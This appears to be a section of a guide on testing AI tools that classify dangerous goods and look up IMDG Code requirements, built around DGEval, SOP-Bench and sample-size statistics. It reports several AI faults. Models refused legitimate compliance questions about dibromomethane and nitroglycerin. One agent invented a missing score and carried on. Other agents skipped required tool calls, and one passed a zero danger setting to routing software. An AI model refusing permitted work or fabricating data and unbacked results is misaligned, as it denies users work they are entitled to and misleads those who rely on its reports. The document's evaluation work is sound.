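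The experts should record how often they differed, but the raw percentage can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Thomas and colleagues had two experts review 100 records of a language model's marking. The experts agreed 66 per cent of the time when rating the model's explanations as precise, plausible or incorrect, but chance alone would have produced 61.2 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (66 − 61.2) / (100 − 61.2), or 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On whether the model's scores were right, a weighted version of kappa was 0.79. A value as low as 0.12 would mean that the marking instructions need rewriting before anyone marks the tool.

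Reference answers can contain errors too. Thomas and colleagues generated 9,443 lookup questions from NCB Hazcheck's own copy of the Dangerous Goods List, and experts reviewed 22 of them. Even if all 22 answers were right, a sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as 13 per cent. The real rate is probably far lower, since the answers came from a maintained table, but a claim that a tool is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time needs better evidence that the reference answers are correct.

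### Keeping the cases from the supplier

The supplier should not see the test cases, because a developer could tune the tool to them. DGEval's questions are hidden for the same reason. Rewording a known case doesn't make it new. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied language-model tests in which many questions come from the same source. Qiu first tried to keep two sets of maths problems apart by separating them within each difficulty level, but 28 to 37 of the original questions ended up in both sets in different versions. If a supplier developed its tool with the data sheet for one brand of pool chlorine, the test should not include that product.

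Repeated attempts also weaken a test. A tool with a true critical error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 cases without a critical error. If the supplier submits five versions with that same error rate, each tested on 300 fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 22 per cent. The approver should therefore record every attempt. Once the supplier has seen a failed case, that case is no longer hidden, so the operator needs unseen cases in reserve.

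### Marking by consequence

The approver has already sorted possible errors into critical and minor, and the markers now apply those grades. A weighted average score can't replace the count of critical errors. In DGEval, experts rated each column of the Dangerous Goods List for importance. They gave the segregation group 1 out of 10, the same as the code for excepted quantities, but gave the course topic on segregation within a container 10 out of 10. The weights may be adequate for ranking models, but a tool could miss every segregation group and lose only 1.3 per cent of the lookup score.

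Partial credit causes a similar problem. Trichlorosilane has two subsidiary hazards. DGEval gives half a mark for naming only one of them, but a declaration that lists only one is wrong.

A validation test should count refusals and referrals separately from each other and from right and wrong answers. DGEval gives refusals a score of zero, and several models refused a question about dibromomethane, apparently on safety grounds. A refusal leaves the clerk without an answer, while a referral passes the case to someone who can give one. Neither is a wrong answer, but they aren't evidence of accuracy either. If a tool refers 200 of 300 cases and gets the other 100 right, only those 100 cases provide evidence about the accuracy of its answers.

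A rule engine needs one run per case, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. DGEval's published scores come from single runs. If a model gets a case wrong one time in five, a single run has a 20 per cent chance of showing the error and ten runs have an 89 per cent chance. The plan should set the number of repeats, add a few rewordings a clerk might use, and count the case as failed if any answer contains a critical error.

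### What a clean test proves

Suppose the tool gets through *n* independent cases with no critical errors. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 cases. Under this rule, 300 clean cases support a claim of "below 1 per cent", and 3,000 support "below 0.1 per cent". The exact number for the second claim is 2,995, according to the manual for the software package reliability.

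A single error raises the bound considerably. The US Army report *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010) gives exact bounds for 100 and 500 cases, and the other rows use the same method.

| Cases | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.66% | 6.16% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.57% | 2.08% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 1.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

To support a claim that the error rate is "below 1 per cent", the test needs 299 cases if there are no errors and 473 if there is one. The plan has to fix the number of cases and the number of errors allowed, because adding cases after a failure until the test passes makes the stated confidence false.

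Every such claim includes two percentages, reliability and confidence, and people mix them up. Collins calculates that 29 clean cases show 90 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, but the report's summary swaps the two figures. Some software also reports a two-sided interval, which puts the upper bound on the error rate after 500 clean cases at 0.74 per cent instead of the one-sided 0.60 per cent.

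The textbook margin of error does not work when a test finds no errors, because it is calculated from the observed error rate and comes out as zero. *Position* (2025) advises against methods of this kind for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several alternatives on right-or-wrong data. With 15 cases, nominal 95 per cent intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the test's own results, contained the true value only 69 per cent of the time. Wilson intervals, which use a formula that allows for small samples, contained it 96 per cent of the time. A supplier who quotes an error bar should say which method produced it.

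A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the markers checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the side effects of medical treatments, warns that finding no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and asks how thorough the detection was. If the markers check only the UN number, they won't notice that a segregation group is missing.

### When the limit is too strict to test

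The carrier in the earlier example wanted at most one undetected critical error in 20,000 bookings a year. If a human check catches 80 per cent of errors, the AI's critical error rate can be no higher than 0.025 per cent. By the rule of three, showing this takes 12,000 test cases with no critical errors, which is more than seven months of the carrier's bookings. Without a human check, it takes 60,000. Few operators could pay two experts to agree on reference answers for that many cases.

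Suppose the carrier can test only 3,000 cases and finds no errors. The tool might still make 20 critical errors a year, so the human check would have to catch 95 per cent of them. The carrier can measure the check's catch rate with seeded cases, which are known errors placed in the normal workflow. If the carrier uses the tool for only a quarter of its bookings, the possible errors fall to five a year, and the check needs to catch only 80 per cent. An approver who can neither confirm the 95 per cent catch rate nor restrict the tool's use in this way has no statistical basis for saying that the tool meets the limit. For a rule engine, inspecting the rules can supply some of the missing evidence.

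### Cases that share a source

The rule of three assumes independent cases. Ten questions about one product are not ten independent cases, because a tool that misreads the product will tend to get all ten wrong. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of questions from each source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of cases.

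Qiu shows that scores on 100 maths problems vary more between repeated samples when the problems share templates. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The 95 per cent confidence intervals that ignored the shared templates contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

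Suppose a supplier reports 300 error-free answers but has asked ten questions about each of 30 products. With a ρ of 0.74, which Qiu found for the maths templates, the design effect is 7.66, so the 300 answers are effectively 39 cases. The upper bound on the error rate is then between 7 and 8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. For coding tasks from shared software projects, Qiu found a ρ of 0.037, which would give a bound of about 1.3 per cent. No one appears to have published a value for dangerous goods questions. Until someone does, the cautious course is to count products instead of questions, which gives 30 cases and a bound of about 10 per cent.

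### Rare goods need their own sample

If 3,000 error-free cases include ten of hydrated calcium hypochlorite, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1 per cent for the whole set but 26 per cent for that product. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, likewise applies the rule of three to age and gender subgroups, using the subgroup's size as *n*.

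If an approver tests ten classes of goods separately and makes such a claim for each at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one claim is wrong can reach 40 per cent. Raising the confidence of each to 99.5 per cent keeps the overall chance at about 5 per cent, but the bound then becomes 5.3/*n*, and "below 1 per cent" takes about 530 clean cases per class.

For calcium hypochlorite, 530 independent cases may not exist. The approver can still test all six entries and every water and chlorine limit that separates them. This will expose a wrong rule but won't give an error rate. Alternatively, the approver can have the tool refer all such cargo to a specialist, which would add little work for a carrier that gets five of these bookings a year.

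### When every field must be right

A supplier may report accuracy for each field separately, but one wrong field makes the whole declaration wrong. If errors in different fields are independent, the chance that all the fields are right is the product of their accuracies. For five fields at 90 per cent each, that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59 per cent.

| Accuracy of each field | All five right, errors independent | Possible range, whatever the correlation |
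|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 50% to 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 75% to 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% to 99% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 99% to 99.8% |

The share of declarations that are fully right ranges from half, if no declaration has more than one error, to 90 per cent, if the errors always fall on the same declarations.

The errors will probably be correlated, because a wrong UN number tends to bring the wrong name, class and packing group with it. If so, more declarations will be fully correct than a calculation assuming independent errors would predict. But the wrong ones will be harder to catch because their fields agree with each other, as when calcium hypochlorite is declared under UN 2465. The test should therefore score whole declarations, and use scores for single fields only to find where the errors come from.

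### The change to Amendment 43-26

A new amendment to the Code always calls for a retest. Amendment 42-24 became mandatory on 1 January 2026. The IMO has since adopted Amendment 43-26, which shippers may use from 1 January 2027 and which enters into force on 1 January 2028, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*. The American classification society ABS gives the same 2028 date in its *Brief*. IMO's *IMDG Code Amendment Cycle 2025-2034* describes a year of overlap as one "when either amendment is valid".

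| Year | Valid edition | Reference answers the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 42-24 | 42-24 |
| 2027 | 42-24 or 43-26 | Both, wherever they differ |
| 2028 | 43-26 | 43-26 |

Throughout 2027 the tool has to apply the edition that the shipper used and show which one that was. Switching it over completely on 1 January 2027 will cause correct shipments under the old edition to be rejected, but if the switch waits until 2028, the tool will give wrong results for shipments under the new edition.

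A random sample is a poor way to test the changeover. Thomas and colleagues estimate that 42-24 changed less than 0.5 per cent of the Code's content. If 0.5 per cent of cases depended on a change, a random sample of 300 would have a 22 per cent chance of containing none of them. The approver should test every listed change that the tool covers. For 42-24, UK P&I Club's *IMO regulatory update 2026* highlights packaging and testing of lithium batteries, stricter rules for charcoal (UN 1361 and 1362) and new UN numbers. For 43-26, DNV mentions batteries and clearer criteria for vehicles, including electric ones.

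A test of a language model needs questions whose answers differ between editions of the regulations, because the model may have learned from text about an older edition. DGEval contains few such questions, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model knows the current edition.

### Other changes that call for a retest

When it launched its recommended practices, DNV said that a conventional certificate, normally valid for three to five years, could become invalid with each data point that an AI system collects. This applies to a system that keeps learning in use. A rule engine or a fixed version of a language model stays the same until the supplier or the operator changes something, so it can be retested after each change instead of at fixed intervals.

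| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Code amendment | Every change the tool covers, plus the regression tests |
| Model, prompt, setting or reference document | The regression tests, then a new hidden sample |
| Trade, commodity or type of customer | A new sample from that traffic |
| What the tool may decide, or for whom | Everything, starting with the plan |
| A critical error has turned up in use | All cases under the same substance or rule, then a new hidden sample |
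| Nothing known, for a year | A random sample of recent bookings |

Settings belong in the table because they can matter as much as the choice of model. On DGEval's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 per cent with step-by-step reasoning turned off and 90.1 per cent with it on the lowest setting. New trades are easier to overlook because the software has not changed, but a pass on a carrier's paint and perfume traffic is little evidence that the tool can handle pesticides.

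Version pinning means that the operator keeps using the version it tested until it chooses to change. For a language model, the pin has to cover the model's dated version, the prompt, the settings and any documents supplied with the question. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing a version, with enough time for the operator to retest. An operator cannot fully pin a tool that searches the open web, because the pages the tool finds will change. If a supplier refuses to pin at all, the test result may no longer apply to the product in use.

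Regression tests are a fixed set of cases, including every case the tool has ever got wrong, that staff run after every change. Staff should compare the old and new versions case by case, because an update that fixes five errors and introduces five others leaves the total score unchanged, and one of the new errors may be critical. The supplier can see these cases, so a clean run shows only that the tool gets them right and is weak evidence of its error rate on new bookings.

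The operator also needs a log of each answer, with the input, the documents, the tool's version, the edition of the Code, and what the clerk did with the answer. If someone discovers that the tool has been confusing UN 2880 with UN 1748, the operator can use the log to find earlier shipments with the same fault and check whether any are still at sea. The operator can also draw the next random sample of bookings from the log. The clerks' corrections can't replace that sample, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed.

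## Testing tools that classify goods and look up their requirements

The most direct evidence on how well language models know the IMDG Code comes from DGEval, a test that Thomas and colleagues at NCB Hazcheck and Durham University released in August 2026. It has 1,678 questions on Amendment 42-24. In April and May 2026, the researchers put them to 13 models from six providers. Many of these models have settings for how much they reason before answering, which makes 35 configurations in total.

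DGEval mainly tests memory, which is close to what a tool needs to look up the requirements for a known UN number. Classifying a new product from its data sheet also takes judgement, and there is much less evidence on how well tools do this.

### The four parts of DGEval

The 520 multiple-choice questions come from Hazcheck's online training courses. The models received them in the same form as trainees do, without access to the Code. One, for example, is about the objective of the UN packaging specification scheme. More than 90 per cent of the questions have four options and one right answer, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. For the second part, the researchers took 360 of these questions, removed the options and asked for free-text answers, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

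The third part has 485 lookup questions from the Dangerous Goods List, such as what the proper shipping name of UN 0004 is (AMMONIUM PICRATE). In the fourth part, the model receives 313 of the course questions and must name the chapter and section of the Code that contains each answer.

| Part | Questions | Best score | Average of the 35 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 520 | 95.8% | 65.7% |
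| Open questions | 360 | 86.5% | 59.1% |
| List lookup | 485 | 89.6% | 54.9% |
| Naming the Code section | 313 | 36.8% | 14.2% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in every part. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second on multiple choice with 90.7 per cent. The averages are less useful because they include some very small models. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored 14.6 per cent on multiple choice, which is worse than guessing.

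Even the best lookup score is far from the limits an approver would set. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10.4 per cent of the marks, while the ceiling on critical errors in the earlier carrier example was 0.025 per cent. Many of the marks would have been lost for minor errors, but if only one in a hundred were lost for a critical error, the model's critical error rate would still be about four times the ceiling.

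The low scores for naming the Code section matter because a clerk has to find the right passage before checking an answer against it. A clerk who relied on the reference the best model gave from memory would look in the wrong place more often than not.

### How DGEval is scored

Most questions earn one mark or none. Where a question has several right answers, the score is

*k* / max(*n*, *m*),

where *n* is the number of right answers, *m* is the number the model gave, and *k* is how many of those were right. A model that names both subsidiary hazards of trichlorosilane and adds a third that doesn't apply gets two thirds of a mark. The formula stops a model from gaining marks by listing everything.

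The course questions cover 20 topics. The score for each part that uses these questions is an average of the topic scores, weighted by the experts' ratings out of 10.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the open answers as correct (1), partial (0.5) or incorrect (0). The two experts who reviewed 100 of its ratings accepted 74 and 71 per cent of them, which is not high. Those ratings were scores from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including clarity and coherence, not the marks used for DGEval's results. A model could be poor at rating clarity but good at judging correctness, or the reverse, so nobody knows how accurate its marks for correctness are.

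The judge and the top-scoring model also both come from Google, and language models sometimes favour answers from their own family. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but did not test for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86.5 per cent on open questions is therefore the least certain of the four best scores, and an approver shouldn't use it as a reason to choose that model over GPT-5.5, which scored 80.0 per cent.

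### How the researchers estimated the human score

Thomas and colleagues compare the multiple-choice results with a human baseline of 83.8 per cent. They reconstructed this baseline because the training platform doesn't record scores below its pass mark of 75 per cent and lets people retake tests as often as they like. The average was 88.4 per cent across all recorded attempts and 87.7 per cent when only each person's first attempt at each test was counted.

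The researchers then estimated the missing scores. They set aside the people with perfect scores, about 11.1 per cent of those who passed, and fitted a beta distribution (a curve for values between 0 and 1) to the other recorded scores. The part of the curve below 75 per cent stands for the failures that the platform didn't record, an estimated 21.4 per cent of everyone. The fitted curve has parameters of 8.91 and 1.93, so its mean is 8.91 / (8.91 + 1.93), or 82.2 per cent. Perfect scores make up 11.1 per cent of the 78.6 per cent who passed, which is 8.7 per cent of everyone. The baseline is then

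0.087 × 100% + 0.913 × 82.2% = 83.8%.

More than a fifth of the scores in this estimate are inferred. If the people with inferred scores did ten points worse on average than the curve implies, the baseline would fall by about two points. The platform also keeps no record of failed attempts, so someone who scored 60 per cent and then 80 would apparently enter the data with a first attempt of 80. The researchers weighted the models' scores by the danger of each topic but describe no such weighting for people's scores.

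None of this is likely to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 12-point lead, so its recall of the course material is probably better than that of people who have just taken the course. GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned on was the only other model to beat the baseline, by a smaller margin.

An approver, though, needs a comparison between a clerk and a tool that can both consult the Code, and DGEval doesn't include one. Clerks at work can open the Code or use a compliance program, and Thomas and colleagues expect people to do considerably better that way than from memory.

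### Stowage and segregation results

Across all 35 configurations, multiple-choice scores averaged 82 to 85 per cent for classification and documentation topics, but 49 to 50 per cent for stowage and for segregation on board. A model that could answer only about a third of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest would score 50 per cent. In a press release on the study, the National Cargo Bureau (NCB, 2026) attributes the gap to a general lack of operational knowledge rather than a weakness of any one AI system.

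The gap is much smaller for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It lost only 4.2 per cent of the marks in the multiple-choice score, and the three main topics on stowage and segregation carry 19 per cent of the weight. Even if it lost all those marks on these three topics, it would still average 78 per cent on them. The results by job are similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.8 per cent on questions relevant to people who load ships and 98.8 per cent on those for packers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 70.8 and 82.3 per cent, so it would have passed as a packer but failed as a ship loader.

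The lookup questions show a more serious weakness. The table gives average scores for some columns of the Dangerous Goods List. The number of questions for each column is estimated from its weight, since the researchers sampled more questions for columns they considered more important.

| Column | Average score, all configurations | Share of the lookup score | Approximate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
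| Class | 74.3% | 12.8% | 62 |
| Packing group | 71.0% | 6.4% | 31 |
| Stowage code | 39.8% | 2.6% | 13 |
| Stowage category | 36.1% | 2.6% | 13 |
| Segregation code | 25.5% | 2.6% | 13 |
| Special provisions | 21.3% | 2.6% | 13 |
| Segregation group | 18.4% | 1.3% | 6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got every class right but scored only 51.5 per cent on stowage codes and 79.2 per cent on segregation groups. Stowage codes include SW1 and SW11, which require planners to protect calcium hypochlorite from heat and sun. The stowage score is based on only about 13 questions, so the model's true score could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Even three quarters would be too low for a tool that gives stowage advice from memory, so the model is unsuitable for that use despite the small sample.

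The four stowage and segregation columns together make up only 9 per cent of the lookup score, so a model could get all four wrong and still score 91 per cent. That is higher than the best score in the study. An approver who sees a DGEval lookup score in a sales brochure should ask for the results by column.

The lookup questions also leave out some of the harder entries. To avoid ambiguity, the researchers excluded any combination of UN number and shipping name that has more than one variant. Hydrated calcium hypochlorite, UN 2880, can be in packing group II or III, so this rule would probably exclude it. A clerk still has to handle such entries, and mistakes often happen when choosing between the variants.

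### Web search

Thomas and colleagues turned off web search for the main test, although most consumer chatbots use it by default. They then tried web search with three small models that had little or no reasoning turned on.

| Model | Lookup, no search | Lookup, with search | Multiple choice, no search | Multiple choice, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 69.3% | 57.9% | 51.0% |
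| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9% | 87.8% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2% | 81.9% | 53.6% | 53.2% |

Search raised the lookup scores by 25 points on average but barely changed the multiple-choice average, probably because the contents of the list are on various websites, while many course questions ask the reader to apply a rule. The cost varied widely. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, search multiplied the cost of the lookup questions by 538 for a gain of 5.6 points. Search wasn't tested with the larger models or on the questions about Code sections, where it might have helped a good deal.

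Even with search, the three models lost between 12 and 31 per cent of the lookup marks. They may have found unofficial or outdated copies of the list, or misread accurate ones. A supplier can avoid most of these errors by having ordinary software fetch the row from a licensed, maintained copy of the list, leaving the language model only to identify the row the user needs. The test can then focus on whether the tool picked the right row and also fetched the provisions that row refers to.

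### A model trained on maritime rules

LLaMarine is a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that its developers trained further on maritime regulations. It scored 35.7 per cent on multiple choice and 20.0 per cent on lookup. The ordinary Llama 3.3 of the same size scored 36.3 and 23.0 per cent.

NCB says that LLaMarine did no better than "its unmodified base model", but the study compared LLaMarine, which is built on Llama 3.1, with the later Llama 3.3. The extra training may have helped, but only enough to make up for the older base model. The training text also covered maritime regulation in general, so the result can't show whether training on dangerous goods rules would work. It does show that a supplier's description of its model as "maritime" can't replace test results.

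### Questions the models refused to answer

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused four questions at every reasoning setting, including the dibromomethane question and others about pathogens and inhalation toxicity. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also refused the dibromomethane question, and GPT-5.5 refused one about nitroglycerin.

Four refusals in 1,678 questions hardly affect a model's score, but they could be a nuisance to a carrier of toxic substances or explosives, whose staff would meet refusals far more often than the average rate. Thomas and colleagues consider a model unreliable for this work if it can't tell a compliance question from a malicious one. An operator can deal with most of the risk by finding out in advance which cargoes cause refusals and sending questions about them to a specialist.

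### How much weight DGEval can bear

NCB, the organisation behind DGEval, has something to gain from the results. It recommends checking AI-assisted lookups by hand against the published Code, or using them together with an automated system such as its own rule engine, Hazcheck Validate. DGEval didn't test a rule engine on the same questions, so it doesn't show that one does better. Hazcheck's engine would presumably do very well on the lookup part, since the reference answers come from Hazcheck's copy of the list. The finding that two general-purpose models beat trainees is more believable because it doesn't help sell compliance software.

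The scores come from single runs, so small differences between settings may be chance. That may be true of GPT-5.4 Mini's fall from 47.5 to 46.4 per cent on lookup when it did more reasoning, which the researchers attribute to "overthinking". Repeating the test would have cost little, and anyone testing a language model for an operator can afford to do so. At the study's price of $8.58 per 1,000 questions, ten full runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro at its highest setting would cost about $144.

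Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since the study, and nobody appears to have published a retest as of October 2026. The newer models may well score higher. An approver therefore shouldn't use the 2026 scores to reject a tool built on a newer model, and the supplier can't claim Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for it. Hazcheck plans a server that will mark submitted answers under a licence agreement, without revealing the questions. Once it is running, a supplier's own score could help an approver decide which tools to test fully.

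Thomas and colleagues want people to keep checking the answers until models consistently score 100 per cent in every operationally sensitive area. A model with a perfect score on a fixed set of questions could still make errors on other cargo, so the approver's own limit and test plan are a better basis for the decision.

### Classifying a product takes more than recall

The models' high scores on DGEval's classification topics could give a false sense of security, because those questions test knowledge of the classification procedure. None of them requires the model to find the right entry for a real product from its data sheet.

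To classify "pool shock granules" from a booking and its attached data sheet, for example, a tool has to identify the product as calcium hypochlorite, find the available chlorine and water content, determine whether the product is also corrosive, and choose among six UN numbers. If the sheet gives 70 per cent available chlorine and 10 per cent water, the product is hydrated and goes under UN 2880, or UN 3487 if it is also corrosive. A tool that uses the chlorine content but not the water content will choose UN 1748. A model that has memorised the whole list could still make this mistake, and every detail it gives for UN 1748 could be correct.

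People's mistakes may come mainly from how they do routine work. Costha, an industry association, and J. J. Keller surveyed 253 hazardous materials professionals, 83 per cent of them in road transport. According to Truck News' *Routine paperwork errors remain top hazmat compliance risk, study shows*, they named misclassification among the most common errors of the past 12 months, along with faults in documents, marking, labelling and packaging. The survey's report attributes most compliance problems to routine tasks that people rush, repeat or do slightly differently each time, rather than to ignorance of the rules. These are opinions and give no error rate. But if they are right, a tool could help by making the same comparison properly every time, which a quiz about the Code wouldn't measure.

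### Errors in the safety data sheet

A classification tool depends heavily on the safety data sheet, which may be wrong. Truck News reports that Costha and J. J. Keller advise companies to review the sheets for new products and not to assume that a supplier understands the rules just because it ships the product.

Suppose the safety data sheet for the pool chlorine lists 10 per cent water among the ingredients, but section 14 gives UN 1748, the number for the dry product. A tool that copies section 14 will return the wrong number and can quote the sheet to support it. A better tool would detect the conflict between the two sections and prompt the shipper to confirm which is right.

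Copying also sets a minimum error rate. If a share *s* of bookings arrive with a wrong entry in section 14, a tool that copies the section will be wrong in at least that share of bookings, however well it reads the documents. In an invented example where *s* is 2 per cent for the carrier with 20,000 bookings a year, the tool would give at least 400 wrong answers a year, while a ceiling of 0.025 per cent allows five.

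A test will miss this problem if the markers take their reference answers from section 14, because a tool that copies section 14 will then score 100 per cent. The experts must work out each answer from the composition and test data, and they should note every sheet whose section 14 is wrong. Their notes will give the operator an estimate of *s* for its own customers, which is more useful than a national figure because suppliers differ.

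The random sample may contain too few faulty safety data sheets to show how the tool handles them. The approver can create more by taking 50 sound sheets and changing the UN number in section 14 to that of a similar entry, then count how often the tool flags the error. Some sheets should also have a plausible error in the composition. This may make it impossible to determine from the sheet which section is right, in which case the tool should refer the booking to a person.

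### The dangerous goods procedure in SOP-Bench

*SOP-Bench*, an Amazon study by Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025), tested whether AI agents (language models that can run other software) can follow a company's written procedures. One of its ten procedures, dangerous goods classification, has 327 tasks. The agent receives information from a safety data sheet, handling guidelines, transport requirements and disposal guidelines. It uses software tools to get a severity score from 1 to 5 for each, adds the four scores, and places the product in a class from A to D.

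The researchers tested two agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. One called the tools directly, and the other, a ReAct agent, wrote out its reasoning between calls. The last column below is derived from the others.

| Agent | Tasks finished | Right, of those finished | Right, of all tasks | Wrong answers, of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tool calls | 68% | 87% | 59% | 9% |
| ReAct | 83% | 96% | 80% | 3% |

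The 80 per cent success rate is better than it looks, because in most of the failures the agent didn't finish the task. In a real workflow, a person would handle those bookings, leaving only the 3 per cent that were false answers for somebody to catch.

However, the procedure doesn't follow the Model Regulations, which have no classes A to D and don't add hazards together. In the procedure, a product that scores 5 on one document and 1 on each of the other three has a total of 8, the same as a product that scores 2 on all four. Under the IMDG Code, a product that meets the criteria for a single class is dangerous goods, however harmless it is in other respects. A language model also wrote the procedure and the data under human supervision, and the researchers warn against using the procedures in real operations. Despite the exercise's name, a supplier's SOP-Bench score doesn't prove that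 its tool can classify dangerous goods.

The study is still useful because it shows how the agents went wrong. In a procedure for moderating online content, a tool that calculated a trust score sometimes failed, and the agent made up a score between 0 and 100 and carried on. A classification agent that can't open a data sheet might similarly invent a flash point, so the test should include some files that won't open and tools that return an error.

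Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, reran 13 procedures from a later version of SOP-Bench with four newer models in July and August 2026. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, the agents called fewer than half of the required tools but still reached the right answer in 2.1 to 4.5 per cent of all runs. In a procedure for verifying businesses, such runs produced 31 to 49 per cent of the right answers, depending on the model.

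An agent that sees the pool chlorine brand name HTH and answers UN 1748 without opening the data sheet will be right whenever the product is dry. An ordinary test would count those answers as correct, and the first hydrated product would be shipped under the wrong UN number. The approver can detect this shortcut by checking the log to see whether the agent opened the sheet, or by testing the agent with pairs of sheets that differ only in water content. If it gives the same UN number for both, it hasn't used the water content.

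Schabert and Peters also tried giving the agents one step at a time, releasing the next only after the agent reported that it had finished. The share of runs that reached the right answer with most of the work skipped fell to 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. On the dangerous goods procedure, one model went from six different sequences of tool calls to one. The share of right answers backed by the required tool calls rose on that procedure by an average of 3.1 points over the four models, though the researchers give no margin of error for single procedures. Over all the procedures, however, the three more capable models gave 2.5 to 4.7 points fewer right answers, and the runs cost two to three times as much. The method may still be worthwhile for dangerous goods, because an auditor can see which step failed, but the operator should test the agents with and without it on its own cases.

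Schabert and Peters left out a procedure for inspecting warehouse packages because they found a programming fault that made the official answer wrong in 41 per cent of cases for agents that followed the instructions. Reference answers in a published test therefore need checking too. They also cite results from the later version of SOP-Bench in which Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4 per cent of tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3 per cent, so an operator shouldn't assume that a newer model is better.

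### Products sold online

Online retailers have to classify very large catalogues, often using only a seller's title and description, with no data sheet. Nail polish remover, power banks and pool chlorine may all be listed as ordinary household products.

Research on automated product classification is only indirectly relevant here. *LLM-Based Robust Product Classification in Commerce and Compliance* (2024) covers the general task of assigning products to categories. In the deployments it describes, the software suggests a category, and the user alone is responsible for accepting, rejecting or changing it. This may be reasonable for tax or customs categories, but for dangerous goods it leaves the decision to a seller who may know nothing about the transport rules.

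An early error can also spread to other software. *Think out of the package* (2020) describes a model that recommends packaging for online orders by predicting how likely a product is to be damaged in each type of package. Its inputs include the product's title, category, dimensions and weight, and a flag that marks it as hazardous. If the flag is wrong, nothing in the model's design would correct it.

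Overall accuracy is a poor measure for a retailer's catalogue because most products are harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a retailer lists 100,000 products and 2 per cent of them are dangerous. A program that marks everything as harmless would be 98 per cent accurate. A much better program that misses only a tenth of the dangerous products would still leave 200 unflagged. If each of those sells 50 times a year, 10,000 parcels a year would go undeclared. The retailer should therefore count missed products and missed parcels separately, and have someone check the best-selling products by hand.

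### Checking what the tool passes on

A tool can classify a product correctly and then send the wrong hazard information to the next system. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs for safety testing, includes a case in which an agent reads the details of a hazardous cargo correctly but then requests a route with the danger setting at 0, so the routing software calculates a route for a harmless load. One example can't show how common this error is, but a test that marked only the agent's written answer could easily miss it.

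For a booking tool, the marker should compare the reference answer with the record that reaches the booking system. If the clerk's screen shows UN 2880 but the record contains UN 1748 or lacks the segregation group, the case counts as a critical error.

### A test plan for a classification tool

This plan is for a tool that reads a safety data sheet and proposes an entry to a trained clerk. The limit the approver has set determines the size of the random sample. The other sets are for finding particular faults and can be much smaller.

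| Set of cases | How to build it | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Recent bookings | Random sample, with the documents as the customers sent them | Stay within the limit for critical errors |
| Pairs around a boundary | Change one value, such as available chlorine from 38% to 40% | Change from UN 2208 to UN 1748 |
| Missing facts | Remove the water content or flash point | Ask for the fact or refer the case |
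| Contradictory sheets | Change the UN number in section 14 | Report the contradiction |
| Mixtures under N.O.S. names | Use real products, including acids | Give the right entry, chemical name and segregation group |
| Harmless products | Use products with alarming names or ingredients | Leave them unclassified |
| Likely refusals | Use toxic, infectious and explosive goods | Answer or refer the case |
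| Broken inputs | Use unreadable scans and tools that return errors | Report the failure without inventing data |

Once the experts have agreed on the reference answers, the tester runs every case several times through the complete system, with the settings and data sources that the clerks will use. For an agent, the tester also keeps the log of which documents it opened and which tools it called. The tester should list separately any right answer that the agent gave without opening the safety data sheet, and the approver should treat it as a failure if the product's entry depends on a fact in the sheet.

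Two comparisons on the random sample are also worth running. In the first, a simple program copies the UN number from section 14. In the second, the operator's clerks classify the same products in their usual way, with the Code available and without seeing the tool's answers. The clerks' results show whether the tool improves on present practice, and the program's results show whether the tool's reasoning adds anything to what the chemical's supplier has already written.

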